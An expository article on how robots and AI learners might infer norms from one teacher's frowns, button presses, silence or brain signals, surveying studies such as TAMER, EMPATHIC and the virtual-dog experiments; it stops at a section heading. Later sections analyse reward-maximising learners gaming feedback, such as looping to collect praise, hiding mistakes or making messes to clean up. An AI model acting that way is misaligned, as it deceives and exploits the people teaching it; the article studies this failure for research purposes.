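# Learning norms from one teacher's approval and disapproval

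## What it means to learn norms from a teacher's reactions

Learning norms from a teacher's reactions is a problem in robotics and machine learning. A person watches an artificial system act and responds with a smile, a sharp word or the press of a button, and the system has to work out from these responses which kinds of act are wrong. Researchers who study how robots learn from people have worked on the problem, as have researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people want or as they should. The problem is difficult because a response depends on much more than the act.

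Take a household robot that is looking for a bill. It goes through the post on the kitchen table, picks up an envelope with someone else's name on it, and opens it. Ana, who owns the robot and is teaching it, frowns. Her frown could mean at least four things:

- Opening other people's letters is wrong, and Ana has just seen the robot do it.
- Ana dislikes something about the act that has nothing to do with right and wrong. Perhaps she can't stand torn envelopes.
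- She is tired, and would have frowned at most things this evening.
- She is reacting to something else, such as a message on her phone or the drawer that the robot left open a minute earlier.

More than one of these can be true at once, since Ana may be tired and the act may also be wrong. The robot sees the same frown in every case, but depending on the cause, it should leave the next envelope alone, open it neatly, carry on as before, or carry on and shut the drawer.

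### The terms

The *teacher* is the one person whose reactions the learner uses to find out what it should and should not do. A *reaction* is any visible or measurable response to the learner's conduct, deliberate or not, including a button press, a frown or a brain signal. A reaction becomes *evaluative feedback* when the learner reads it as a positive or negative judgement on something it did. Ho, MacGlashan, Littman and colleagues (2017), who study how people teach one another this way, use a narrower concept, in which one social agent causes a rewarding or unpleasant experience in another in a way ultimately designed to make the other learn. A scolding fits that description, but Ana's frown may not, because she may not have meant to teach anyone.

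A *norm* is a standard by which acts of some kind are wrong, permitted or required, and it holds whether or not anyone reacts. If Ana had been in the garden, she would not have frowned at the robot for opening the letter, but opening it would have been just as wrong. The *teacher's state* is everything about Ana, other than the norm, that changes her reaction: her mood, her tiredness, where she is looking, what she stands to gain, and how she feels about the robot.

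The learner's *policy* is its rule for choosing an act in each situation, such as "open every envelope that might hold a bill". Its *reward function* gives each act or outcome a number, and the learner tries to make the total large over time. A designer might give the robot ten points for finding the bill and take one away for each minute of searching. A robot with that reward function does well by tearing open everything on the table. The designer could add a penalty for opening other people's post, but only if the designer thought of post and the robot could tell from its sensors whose letter it was holding. In *A social learning formalism for learners*, Cederborg and Oudeyer (2014) argue that the second condition applies to hard-coded rewards in general, because a designer has to write them in terms of variables that the robot can observe.

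### What one frown is worth

A learner that cannot tell which reading of the teacher's frown is right can still give each one a probability and revise those probabilities as it sees more reactions. The standard rule for this is Bayesian updating. It requires the probability of a claim before the new evidence (the *prior*), and the probability of the evidence both if the claim were true and if it were false.

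Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.3 that opening someone else's letter is wrong. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that Ana frowns at 80% of wrong acts and at 20% of harmless ones, the latter because she is sometimes tired or thinking of something else. After one frown,

P(wrong | frown) = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63.

The probability has about doubled, but the chance that the act was harmless is still more than one in three. A missing frown is also evidence if Ana was watching, since the same rule would then have lowered the probability to about 0.10.

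The result depends heavily on what the robot assumes about Ana. If she frowns at 60% of harmless acts one evening, a frown raises the probability only from 0.3 to 0.36. Under the original numbers, a second frown would raise the probability to 0.87, but only if the two frowns are independent evidence. If one headache caused both, the second adds very little. The robot also has to estimate Ana's frowning habits, often from the same frowns it is using to judge the letter.

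### Norms, preferences and goals

The calculation was about whether the act is wrong. The robot could instead have estimated whether Ana likes it, and much of alignment research is built around estimating people's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) names three families of methods: inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from what people do; reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system on people's judgements of its output; and direct preference optimization, a later method related to RLHF. All three assume that a reward or utility function is a good model of human preferences.

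Tearing envelopes is a matter of Ana's preference, so if she stops minding, the robot may tear them. The norm against opening her neighbour's letters doesn't depend on what she likes. If she grows curious about his affairs and begins to smile when the robot opens his letters, the norm still holds, but a robot that tracks only her preferences will learn to open them.

A goal is a state of affairs to bring about, in this case Ana having the bill in her hand, and a learner can rank its plans by how well they achieve it. Most norms only rule out some plans, such as opening other people's letters, taking their belongings, or dropping litter, without ranking the rest. A robot could follow all of these norms while doing many different things, or while switched off.

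One argument in AI safety is that prohibitions may be the part to work on, because ordinary AI research already makes systems better at getting things done, and catastrophe comes from a capable system that doesn't know what it must not do. Prohibitions may also be easier to learn than values. People struggle to say what they ultimately value, yet children pick up their society's everyday prohibitions fairly reliably, and a householder can hire a cleaner without a contract clause about not smashing vases. A system that kept to human norms would not necessarily pursue everything that people care about, but it would avoid the worst mistakes while people went on deciding the larger direction for themselves.

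The line between "do" and "don't" is less clear than this suggests. Some norms require action, such as helping an injured person. Inaction can be wrong too, as when a robot stands in a doorway and nobody can get out. Norms also conflict. When a stranger's flat is on fire, a robot that follows a rule against entering uninvited does the wrong thing. A more serious worry is that a capable system with a strong goal and a list of prohibitions is likely to find the nearest plan that the list doesn't cover. If the robot has learned only that it must not tear open envelopes with other names on them, it might hold the letter up to a lamp to read it.

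If the norm is put back into the reward function as a large but finite penalty, the learner will break it whenever the gain exceeds the penalty. It should do so when the flat is burning, but not to avoid a late fee from the gas company.

Engineers also cannot simply copy how people learn norms. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) argues that robots entering human communities must conform to norms, because every human community has them. It also reported that there was no solid cognitive or computational model of how people represent norms, bring them to mind or learn them.

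### From Turing's child machine to one human teacher

The idea of teaching a machine by approval and disapproval is about as old as the study of machine intelligence. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind, which would be simpler than simulating an adult's, and then educating it. Part of the education would use punishment and reward signals, which would make the machine less or more likely, respectively, to repeat whatever happened shortly before the signal. Turing noted that this does not require the machine to have feelings. He had tried it on one "child machine" and taught it a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

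He also saw a limit. If the teacher has no other means of communication, then, roughly speaking, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. He imagined a child learning to recite the poem "Casabianca" through a game of Twenty Questions in which every "no" is a blow. In modern terms, a reaction with two possible values carries at most one bit, so ten of them can single out one rule from at most 1,024 candidates. A noisy teacher conveys less. With the invented numbers above, one look at Ana's face yields about 0.24 bits on whether the act was wrong. (A real face has more than two settings, which raises the ceiling, but then the learner has to decode them.)

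Turing's remedy was to add "unemotional" channels, such as a symbolic language in which the teacher gives orders. Rewards and punishments would teach the machine to obey these orders, and after that the teacher would need far fewer rewards and punishments. The robot learns more from being told "That letter isn't ours" than from a dozen frowns, because the sentence identifies what it got wrong.

He described learning as a search for "a form of behaviour which will satisfy the teacher", and added in brackets that some other criterion might take the teacher's place. A learner could satisfy Ana without respecting the person whose name is on the envelope, and Ana's frowns are direct evidence only of what satisfies her.

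In a 2014 paper, the robotics researcher Thomas Cederborg and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer define the learner's task as figuring out what a human teacher wants it to do. Demonstrations, eye gaze, spoken comments, facial expressions and good/bad buttons all give partial and ambiguous information about what the teacher wants. Because a button press needs interpreting as much as a frown does, they define success by the teacher's *informed preferences* rather than by the total of positive presses. These are roughly what she would want if she knew and understood everything she considers relevant. In one of their examples, a teacher is delighted with a clean apartment but doesn't know that the noise of the cleaning disturbed the neighbours.

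*Artificial learners adopting normative conventions from human teachers* (Cederborg, 2017) surveys work on systems that learn from interactions with one human teacher. It places this work within value learning, the study of systems that learn what to aim for instead of having their aims built in. According to Cederborg, built-in aims fail when designers cannot foresee every situation, or when they ship one system to many people who want different things.

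What an informed teacher would want is still not quite a norm in the sense used here. Ana could know everything about the letter, her neighbour and the law, and still want it opened. Cederborg writes of the normative conventions that a teacher *would like* the learner to adopt, which makes the teacher's wishes the standard. In most households, what an informed teacher would want probably differs little from the norm. But more information would correct only Ana's factual mistakes, so a learner that perfectly followed her informed wishes would adopt her moral mistakes.

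The survey also distinguishes disapproval that gives practical advice, as when a parent discourages sweets because they harm teeth, from disapproval that marks an act as bad in itself. This adds a fifth reading of the frown, that Ana may have been telling the robot not to waste its time because bills never come in handwritten envelopes. What the teacher knows can help to separate the two kinds of disapproval. In Cederborg's example, a parent knows that stealing is profitable and that this particular theft carried no risk. If the parent still disapproves, the likelier meaning is that stealing is wrong. Similarly, if Ana knew that the bill was in that envelope and frowned anyway, advice about where to search is a poor explanation.

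### Learning from one person

Each reaction carries little information, but reactions can cover cases that written rules miss. Ana can frown when a robot reads a guest's postcard aloud at dinner, even if nobody foresaw the case and wrote a rule against it. Frowning takes her no effort, and nobody has to ask her to label examples. Cederborg regards the ability to read such natural signals as a step towards long-term learning in homes and offices. He also expects facial expressions to preserve some distinctions that a button loses. A teacher who presses "good" to console a robot after a failure sends the same signal she would send for a success, but her consoling smile may look different from her pleased one. This is more a reasonable hope than a finding. However, because people react without prompting, many of their reactions have nothing to do with the robot.

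Much of the thinking about norms starts from groups, so a lone teacher is an unusual case. Hadfield (2025), in the talk *Alignment is social*, argues that human societies organise themselves around shared judgements, and that AI systems should align with those rather than with preferences extracted from individuals. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, turn a similar idea into a method. A newcomer to a population assumes that most others comply with a shared set of norms while pursuing their own desires, and it infers those norms from the compliance and violations it sees. Because it watches many people, it may be able to tell one person's peculiar taste from a shared norm.

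A robot in Ana's kitchen has nobody to compare her with. Time helps with some of the confusion. Tiredness comes and goes, so if Ana frowns at opened letters on good days and bad days alike, her mood explains less and less of it. A settled taste doesn't come and go. If "opening other people's letters is wrong" and "Ana hates torn envelopes" predict the same frown with the same probability, Bayesian updating leaves the ratio between them exactly where the prior put it, after one frown or after a thousand. The robot needs a case where the two predictions part, such as a letter to Ana herself, torn open, or a letter to someone else that it has unsealed without a tear. (The second test may of course be wrong to run.)

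Ana's reactions can't distinguish some of her personal tastes from norms. She might dislike anyone reading other people's post for reasons of her own, even though everyone else in the household is happy to share it. Only a verbal explanation or a second person could then show whether her disapproval reflects a norm. RLHF gets second opinions of a kind by pooling many people's judgements, but the robot has only Ana. The person to whom the letter is addressed has the most reason to object, but isn't there to react.

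## From a visible reaction to a judgement on a particular act

The calculations so far assumed that the robot can tell when Ana is frowning. In practice, its camera supplies a stream of pictures of her face, which also moves when she talks, chews or turns away. To conclude that Ana disapproved of the opened letter, the robot has to record her reaction, classify it, turn it into a positive or negative value, and attach that value to one of its recent actions. An error at any step carries through to the final judgement.

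### Reading faces that nobody asked for

People scowl at robot vacuum cleaners without meaning to teach them anything. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tried to learn from such reactions. Seventeen people, mostly computer science students, watched a game called Robotaxi, in which a yellow bus drives around a small grid. The bus earned $6 for each passenger it picked up, and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car. Each observer started with $12 in poker chips, paid $4 to lease the bus for each of three sessions, and exchanged the remaining chips for a gift card at the end. The experimenters said they were recording the observers' reactions "for research purposes" and didn't mention teaching.

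The bus was designed to drive badly so that the observers would have plenty to react to. After each pickup, it chose at random whether to head for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars.

To train a system that reads faces, a designer needs examples of faces labelled with what they meant, which the designer can't observe directly. Because the observers' pay depended on the bus's score, Cui and colleagues could assume that the observers wanted what the score measured. They could then label each stretch of video with the value of the event that had just happened (+6, −1 or −5).

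Existing software measured the observer's facial muscle activity and head pose in each frame, and how quickly the pose changed helped to identify nods and shakes. A neural network took a short window of these measurements, starting at the event, and gave a probability to each of the three values. It received no information about the game, so the same network could later process reactions to a different task. The system began with equal probabilities for all six ways of matching the three values to the three objects, updated them after each event, and chose the most probable match.

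Cui and colleagues scored the result with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair. It is 1 if every pair is in the right order, −1 if every pair is reversed, and 0 on average for random guesses. Six of the researchers first tried the task themselves, watching the faces next to a version of the game with the objects masked. They averaged 0.21, or about 60% of pairs in the right order, which was not clearly better than chance. One of them reached 0.57, or 78% of pairs, so the necessary information was available. The trained network did significantly better than chance on episodes it had not trained on, though these showed the same seventeen people as the training episodes.

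Frowns tended to follow losses and nods tended to follow gains, most often about a second and a half after the event. Smiles were common but not strongly linked to either. Several earlier systems had treated every smile as approval, a rule that would have taught the bus very little in this experiment. The reactions to a $1 loss and a $5 loss also looked much alike. A robot that reads Ana's face in this way might learn that she minds both the open drawer and the opened letter, but not that the letter is far worse.

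Cui and colleagues then tried the mapping live, with ten new observers whose reactions changed what the bus did next. In nine of the ten sessions the bus did better than a randomly driven one, and in seven the system ended up assigning the highest probability to values that would lead to the best driving. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, the researchers recruited friends, ran the sessions in their own homes and did not pay anyone. The lack of payment may have made the task harder, since the observers had less reason to care about the score.

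The last test used a real robot arm that sorted objects into a recycling bin. Fourteen of the original observers earned $2 when it binned a can and lost $1 when it binned anything else. The arm moved too slowly for the short window, so Cui and colleagues averaged the network's "positivity score" over each whole movement and then over all the observers. Ranking the eight movements by this average put about 85% of pairs in the correct order (τ = 0.70). That is a good result for a network trained on reactions to a cartoon bus, but it depended on pooling many people's faces, and Ana's robot has only hers. A norm also needs a line between acceptable and unacceptable acts, which a ranking doesn't provide.

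The network learned to detect whether things were going well for the person watching. That was the right thing to detect in Robotaxi, because the payments had made the observer's interest match the task. But if Ana wants her bill and it turns up inside an envelope addressed to her neighbour, her look of relief may count as a reward for opening the neighbour's envelope.

### How often the reading is right

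A larger experiment allows a rough estimate of the error rate. In *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward*, Li, Hung and Whiteson had 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, 352 of them children, teach a program to play a version of Super Mario. The visitors pressed one key for good play and another for bad while cameras filmed their faces. The experimenters told some of them that their expressions would also train the program, although only the key presses did. Some also saw a leaderboard that ranked them against family members or friends training in the same room. Data from 498 people were usable.

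This time the key presses supplied the labels. A neural network received two seconds of video around each press and predicted which key the trainer had pressed. About 52% of the roughly 207,000 presses were "good", so a system that always answered "good" would have been right about 52% of the time. The network's accuracy on people it had not trained on ranged from 62%, for trainers who had heard nothing about facial expressions and had no leaderboard, to 79%, for trainers who had been told about facial expressions and had a leaderboard.

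Trainers who believed the program could see their faces exaggerated their expressions, and competition also made their expressions livelier. Ana, reading the paper in her kitchen, is closer to the group at 62%.

These errors come on top of Ana's own inconsistency. Suppose, as before, that she frowns at 80% of wrong acts and 20% of harmless ones, but that the robot now misjudges whether she is frowning 21% of the time. It will then register a frown after

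The proportion is 0.8 × 0.79 + 0.2 × 0.21 ≈ 0.67 for wrong acts and 0.2 × 0.79 + 0.8 × 0.21 ≈ 0.33 for harmless ones.

One registered frown raises the probability that opening the letter was wrong from 0.3 to 0.47, where a perfect reader of faces would have reached 0.63. If the robot misreads her 38% of the time, the probability reaches only 0.36. (Predicting a key press isn't quite the same as spotting a frown, so the museum's error rates are only a stand-in here.)

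A simulation with the museum data found a similar drop. In the three groups with lower accuracy, the Mario program learned only slightly more when the network's predictions replaced the key presses than it would have from random feedback. In the group with 79% accuracy, it scored around 10, compared with around 20 when it received the correct sign for every key press. Even this test favoured the method, because the network looked only at moments when a trainer had pressed a key, so it never had to decide whether the trainer was judging anything. A program learning from Ana would have to decide this, because she doesn't mark when she is judging.

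### Whether faces show what people feel

A more basic objection to reading faces comes from *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), which argues that facial movements do not reliably reveal emotions. Angry people often don't scowl, and people also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. Expressions also vary with the situation and the culture. If this is right, a robot that labels Ana's face "angry" and then reasons from her anger to the letter is starting from an unreliable label.

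The Robotaxi data fit the objection, as the smiles show. But the Robotaxi network mapped muscle movements directly to the value of an event, without classifying emotions, so it needed only a statistical connection between the two among those people and in that game. The objection is therefore a serious problem for a general-purpose emotion detector, but much less of one for this kind of mapping.

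For one person in one setting, the requirement is weaker still. If Ana presses her lips together more often after acts she objects to than after other acts, the robot can use that reaction, even if pressed lips mean something else on everyone else's face and even if she feels something closer to embarrassment than anger. Cui and colleagues expected training on a particular user to work better than one mapping for everybody, although the mapping they tested came from all seventeen observers together. They also describe an earlier system by Veeriah and colleagues that learned from a user's expressions, using negative feedback given by hand as the supervision.

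A personal mapping requires labelled examples. Because Ana isn't paid per envelope, she would have to press a button or say "no" often enough for the robot to learn how her face looks at those moments. The mapping may also fail when the setting changes. With guests at the table, Ana might smile politely while the robot reads out their post.

### Signals from the brain

Another option is to read the person's brain activity instead of their face. When a person notices a mistake, electrodes on the scalp can pick up a characteristic electrical response known as an *error-related potential*. It is involuntary, and the person doesn't have to stop and press anything. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used it as part of the reward for a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a can and carry it past four obstacles.

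The recordings came from a public dataset in which twelve people had watched a robot make unexpected movements. For each person, Kim and colleagues trained a decoder on the other eleven and used it to estimate the probability *p* that a stretch of that person's brain activity contained an error response. Accuracy was typically between 70% and 90%, though for some people it was barely above chance. The researchers used 1 − *p* as the reward from the brain signal and combined it with the ordinary rewards of the task.

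With only the ordinary rewards for success and collisions, the arm completed none of its attempts in the last third of training. With the brain signal added, it completed 39%. With a reward that engineers designed by hand to guide it along a good path, it completed 54%. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points for the brain-signal version.

In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025) tested how much weight to give the signal, using the same twelve people. They changed the formula to 0.5 − *p*. The earlier formula gave zero reward to an act that the decoder was sure was an error, whereas the new one penalises that act and gives a reward near zero when the decoder is uncertain. Success rose from 22% without the signal to 37% at a weight of 0.3, then fell to 14% at a weight of 0.5. At the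 highest weight the arm also had the fewest collisions. Kim and colleagues suggest that heavy weighting amplifies the noise in the signal and makes the arm too cautious. In the earlier experiment, by contrast, the highest weight, 0.7, gave the best returns. The weights aren't directly comparable because the reward formulas differ, but together the results give a designer little guidance on how heavily to weight the signal.

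A larger problem with both experiments is that none of the twelve people ever saw the simulated arm. The system replayed brain activity recorded while they watched another robot, and the follow-up describes the recordings as streaming through the decoder in sequence. Neither paper explains how a recorded error response came to coincide with an error by the arm. If the recordings ran regardless of what the arm did, they carried no information about its acts, and something else must have caused the improvement. A convincing test would have people watch the arm while it learns from them.

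Even a perfect decoder would detect something narrower than disapproval, because the recorded responses came from people whose expectations a robot had just violated. If Ana's robot has opened the neighbour's letters every morning for a month, it may no longer surprise her, and her brain might then produce no error response, even though the act is as wrong as it was on the first day.

### Which act the reaction was about

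Even if the robot correctly reads the frown as negative, it still has to decide what the frown was about. This is the problem of *credit assignment*. Real reactions take time, and the robot may have done two more things before the teacher reacts, although the survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes evaluative feedback as instant.

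Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, deal with the delay in a system called TAMER, which learns to predict a trainer's feedback and picks the act with the best prediction. When its acts come quickly, TAMER spreads each piece of feedback over the recent ones. It does this with a probability distribution for how long people take to respond. An act's share is the probability that the feedback was aimed at it, found by adding up the distribution over the period between the start of that act and the start of the next:

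share of an act = F(time since it began) − F(time since the next act began)

Here F(x) is the probability that a response takes x seconds or less. No act follows the latest one, so its second term is zero. Knox and Stone assume that nobody responds in under 0.2 seconds.

Say that the robot pulls open a drawer, tears open the letter and reaches for the next envelope, starting a new act every 0.6 seconds. Ana frowns one second after it began tearing. One of the example distributions in the TAMER paper is a gamma distribution, a lopsided hump with a long tail, with shape 2 and scale 0.28. Starting that hump at 0.2 seconds gives

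F(x) = 1 − (1 + u)e^(−u), where u = (x − 0.2) / 0.28.

So F(0.4) is 0.16, F(1.0) is 0.78 and F(1.6) is 0.96, and the frown divides as follows.

| Act | Began before the frown | Share of the frown |
|---|---|---|
| Pulls open the drawer | 1.6 s | 0.96 − 0.78 = 0.18 |
| Tears open the letter | 1.0 s | 0.78 − 0.16 = 0.62 |
| Reaches for the next envelope | 0.4 s | 0.16 |

The remaining 0.04 goes to whatever the robot did before that. TAMER then adjusts its prediction for each act in proportion to that act's share.

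The robot has attributed most of Ana's disapproval to the right act, but some of it to opening the drawer. This error tends to correct itself if the robot also opens drawers on other occasions and Ana approves. If it always reaches for another envelope straight after tearing one open, it will keep attributing her disapproval to both acts, and may become less likely to pick up any post.

The answer also depends on using the right delay. Knox and Stone's trainers pressed keys, while the frowns in Robotaxi most often came about 1.47 seconds after the event. If the same hump peaks at 1.47 seconds instead, the drawer gets 0.43 of the blame, the earlier acts get the rest, and tearing the letter gets none. A robot that watches faces therefore needs delays measured from faces, ideally Ana's.

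Some reactions come too early for any such distribution to cover. Cui and colleagues found reactions clustering from 2.8 seconds before an event to 3.6 seconds after it, and the early ones make sense if an observer could see the bus heading for a parked car. Ana may well frown while the robot's hand is still moving towards the envelope. TAMER credits a reaction only to earlier events, so it would attribute her frown to something the robot had already done.

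Knox and Stone also assume that the trainer is watching and that each piece of feedback is aimed at a single act, though they admit the second assumption will sometimes be wrong. They leave for later work the cases where the behaviour is hidden or its results come late, as with many norm violations. Suppose Ana finds the opened letter at nine in the evening, while the robot is loading the dishwasher. If the robot applies her disapproval only to what it did in the last few seconds, it will learn that she disapproves of loading the dishwasher.

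### When the teacher does nothing

The robot opens the letter, and Ana's face doesn't move. She may think nothing is wrong, she may be looking at her phone, or she may have given up on correcting the robot. Knox and Stone's TAMER skips the update when there is no feedback, because the trainer may not be paying attention or may have stopped training. This is cautious, but it loses information if the teacher tends to stay silent in some cases and speak up in others.

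Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Something from Nothing*, found that people have different habits when giving feedback. Some trainers mostly reward correct acts and let mistakes pass, so their silence is a sign of disapproval. Others mostly punish mistakes and say nothing about correct acts, so their silence is closer to approval.

What the robot should infer from Ana's silence depends on whether she mainly praises or mainly scolds, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the robot again starts with a probability of 0.3 that opening the letter is wrong. If Ana mainly praises, she might stay silent after 90% of wrong acts and 30% of acceptable ones, so her silence raises the probability to 0.56. If she mainly scolds, she might stay silent after 30% of wrong acts and 90% of acceptable ones, so her silence lowers it to about 0.13. If the robot thinks the two habits are equally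 likely, it expects silence after 60% of both wrong and acceptable acts, and the probability stays at 0.3.

Loftin and colleagues' approach treats the trainer's habit of giving or withholding feedback as another unknown and infers it from the record of feedback, helped by acts the trainer has already judged openly. If Ana has clearly told the robot not to put knives in the toy box, and later says nothing as she watches it put them there, this suggests that she lets mistakes pass. The robot should then consider it more likely that her silence about the letter also followed a mistake. Algorithms of this kind learned the desired behaviour faster than ones that treated feedback simply as a number to add up.

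The inference works only if the habit is fairly stable and the teacher is paying attention. Trainers tend to give less feedback as a session goes on, so a silence that meant "wrong" in the first ten minutes may later mean only that Ana has stopped watching.

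## Reactions as rewards to collect or as messages to interpret

Once the robot has tied Ana's frown to the opened letter, it records an entry such as "opened the letter: −1", but it still needs a rule for using the number. On the *reward reading*, −1 is a penalty, and the robot should act to maximize its total over time. On the *message reading*, −1 is Ana's way of telling the robot that opening the letter was the wrong thing to do. The total doesn't matter, and the robot uses the entry only as evidence about which acts are right.

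The two readings lead to the same behaviour when the learner makes a single choice. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) point out in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* that a learner that only has to press a particular lever will press it whether it wants the reward or takes the reward to mean "correct". The readings lead to different behaviour when one act creates the opportunity for another.

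### Every algorithm rests on a reading of the teacher

Cederborg argues that any algorithm that learns from a teacher contains an interpretation of her behaviour, even if its designer never wrote one down. One such interpretation is "imitate the teacher", which fails if she eats sweets in front of the television. She may not want her robot to do the same, and she certainly doesn't want it to find a more efficient way to damage teeth. Another is "maximise presses of the good button minus presses of the bad one", which sounds just as reasonable. Cederborg tests it by asking how a designer would respond if a learner maximised that score in ways nobody had planned.

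Suppose a learner treats a teacher's praise and scolding as rewards and penalties. If she praises more than she scolds, and stops reacting once it has mastered the task, it can collect more praise by learning slowly. If she scolds more than she praises, it can avoid further scolding by becoming so unpleasant to teach that she gives up. It can also hide its mistakes, or make a mess in secret and earn praise for cleaning it up. A designer who wanted only good evaluations should be satisfied with these strategies. If the designer is dismayed instead, they wanted a learner that does what the teacher wants, and built in the wrong interpretation of her button presses.

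A learner that treats reactions as messages gains nothing from these tricks. A teacher who scolds all day teaches it a lot about which acts to avoid, so it has no reason to drive her away.

Cederborg's argument concerns what a thorough reward maximiser would do. A weak one might never discover that making a mess brings more reward, so its designer could keep believing that the interpretation was sound.

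### A robot that opens letters in order to reseal them

The mess example is easy to put into numbers. The robot has found Ana's bill and is standing beside her with it, while the neighbour's letter lies sealed on the table. Ana reacts to each act as it comes:

| Act | Ana's reaction |
|---|---|
| Opens the neighbour's letter | −1 |
| Puts the letter back in its envelope | +1 |
| Tapes the envelope shut | +1 |
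| Returns it to the neighbour's pile | +1 |
| Hands Ana the bill, which ends the session | +1 |

None of these reactions is odd, but after the three repairs the letter is sealed and back on its pile, and the robot is where it started with a net reward of 2. If it goes round this loop *n* times before handing over the bill, its total is 2*n* + 1, compared with 1 if it hands over the bill at once. A session of up to twenty acts leaves time for four loops, which bring the total to 9.

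Reinforcement learning systems usually count later rewards for less. They multiply a reward that is *t* acts away by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. One loop is then worth

L = −1 + γ + γ² + γ³,

and looping for ever is worth L / (1 − γ⁴), since each loop begins four acts after the last. For γ = 0.9, this comes to about 4.2. Handing over the bill is worth only 1, so Ana never gets it. For γ = 0.5, endless looping is worth −0.13 and the robot finishes straight away. The switch happens at a γ of about 0.74, so in this case the more far-sighted robot behaves worse.

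A robot that reads each reaction as a verdict on the act instead learns from the same five reactions that opening the letter is wrong, and that if a letter is already open, putting it back, taping it and returning it are right. It also learns that when the letter is sealed and the bill is in its hand, handing over the bill is right, so it does that. Learning how to repair an opened letter gives the robot no reason to open one.

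Ana could stop the reward-maximising robot from looping by changing her reactions. If she deducted 4 points for opening the letter, each loop would leave the robot 1 point worse off. She could also stop praising the repairs. A bigger reward for finishing is less dependable, because a patient robot can loop first and collect it afterwards. But all of these remedies require Ana to foresee the loop and calculate the points, and people don't usually make such calculations before they react.

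Such a loop is called a *positive reward cycle*. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) explain why it is hard to avoid. If a trainer feeds a pigeon for each step towards a button, stepping away also becomes valuable, because the pigeon can then step back towards the button for more food. The trainer has to punish every retreat, and the number of reactions needed grows with the number of stages in the task.

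### How people reward and punish a virtual dog

Treating reactions as rewards would be safe enough if people naturally avoided creating positive reward cycles. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether they do, using a virtual dog on a grid of nine tiles. The dog had to follow a path along two edges from the bottom left corner to a house at the top right, keeping off the other four tiles, which were garden.

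Thirty-nine people recruited online watched 24 different dogs take one step each, which covered every possible move. After each step, they set a slider between a mild electric shock (−1) and a few treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. On average, their settings added up to +1.20 for walking up the path, turning off through the garden and returning to the starting tile, so a dog that wanted treats would have done well to keep repeating that loop.

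These people may have thought that dogs mind a scolding much more than they enjoy praise, which would make the sum misleading. The 2019 article by Ho and colleagues analyses the same data further and checks this against the participants' opinions about which mixtures of reward and punishment a dog would like. By their own ratings and answers, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that would leave the dog better off.

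The researchers also tested whether people treat a biscuit as an incentive and praise as a message. They gave 40 new people a scale of purely physical reactions (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and another 40 a purely verbal one. The results were almost the same, with 36 people in the physical group and 35 in the verbal group creating loops. People seem to have used even biscuits and shocks to comment on what the dog had done.

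Isolated steps are an unusual way to train anything, so another 37 people each trained one dog over eight simulated days. The dog improved on a fixed schedule, whatever they did. On the last day it walked the loop, and they still gave it an average reward of 0.67 for doing so. In a longer version with 41 people, the dog performed perfectly for seven days before walking the loop. The average reward for the loop was then 0.19, which was not reliably different from zero, although people still rewarded the correct steps along the path.

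In the last set of three experiments, 540 people each spent ten simulated days training one of six programs that actually learned. Four of the programs maximised reward, and two used the feedback to infer which behaviour the trainer wanted. People taught all six to stay on the path. The two inferring programs usually went on to learn the whole task, whereas the maximisers tended to stay outside the house collecting praise. All six could learn the whole task from a simulated teacher that rewarded only arrival at the house and punished backward steps and trips into the garden.

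Programs that were better at maximising reward were also harder to train, as Cederborg's argument would predict. The weaker ones finished more often because they failed to find the loop that earned the most reward. People whose dogs were exploiting them did not give less reward, and in one experiment they gave slightly more to the programs that planned ahead. The results were similar when the learner was a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without stepping on a white carpet.

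This is strong evidence that people don't give rewards as if the learner will try to maximise them, at least when they are training cartoon dogs and children on a small grid. Ho and colleagues infer that real children and dogs probably treat feedback as communication too, since people succeed in teaching them, but did not test this. All participants used sliders or buttons. Cederborg warns that people may mean something different by a button press than by a smile, so the result gives only indirect support for reading Ana's face in the same way.

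### Correct or merely allowed

A learner that treats reactions as messages still has to work out what they mean. In the message model used in these experiments, a reward means "this was the correct step" and a punishment means "this was not". To compare this with what people do, Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 original trainers by how similar their ratings were. Fifteen fitted the model well, 16 formed a group that neither model had predicted, and the other eight fell into several smaller groups.

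These 16 participants rewarded the dog for stepping onto any path tile, even in the wrong direction, and punished it for stepping onto the garden. Ho and colleagues call this *state training*, because the reaction depended on the type of tile the dog reached. Eleven of the 16 had mentioned the house when describing the task, so most of them had understood it. They may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" before teaching the route, or assumed that the dog could already tell a path from a garden.

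State training resembles the teaching of norms. The path was allowed and the garden was forbidden, and the teacher's reaction depended on which of the two the dog was on, whether or not it was getting closer to the house. If Ana teaches like this, she will smile when the robot moves her own letters from one end of the table to the other, which is harmless but useless. A robot that takes a smile to mean "correct step" would conclude that she wants her letters moved, and might keep moving them. If it took the smile to mean "allowed", it would learn what it may do and get its goal from somewhere else.

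A robot can also make the opposite error. If its teacher frowns when it picks up a gardening catalogue while looking for a bill, the frown may only mean that the bill is somewhere else. A robot that takes every frown to mean "forbidden" could then refuse to touch gardening catalogues at all.

### Punishments that do no harm

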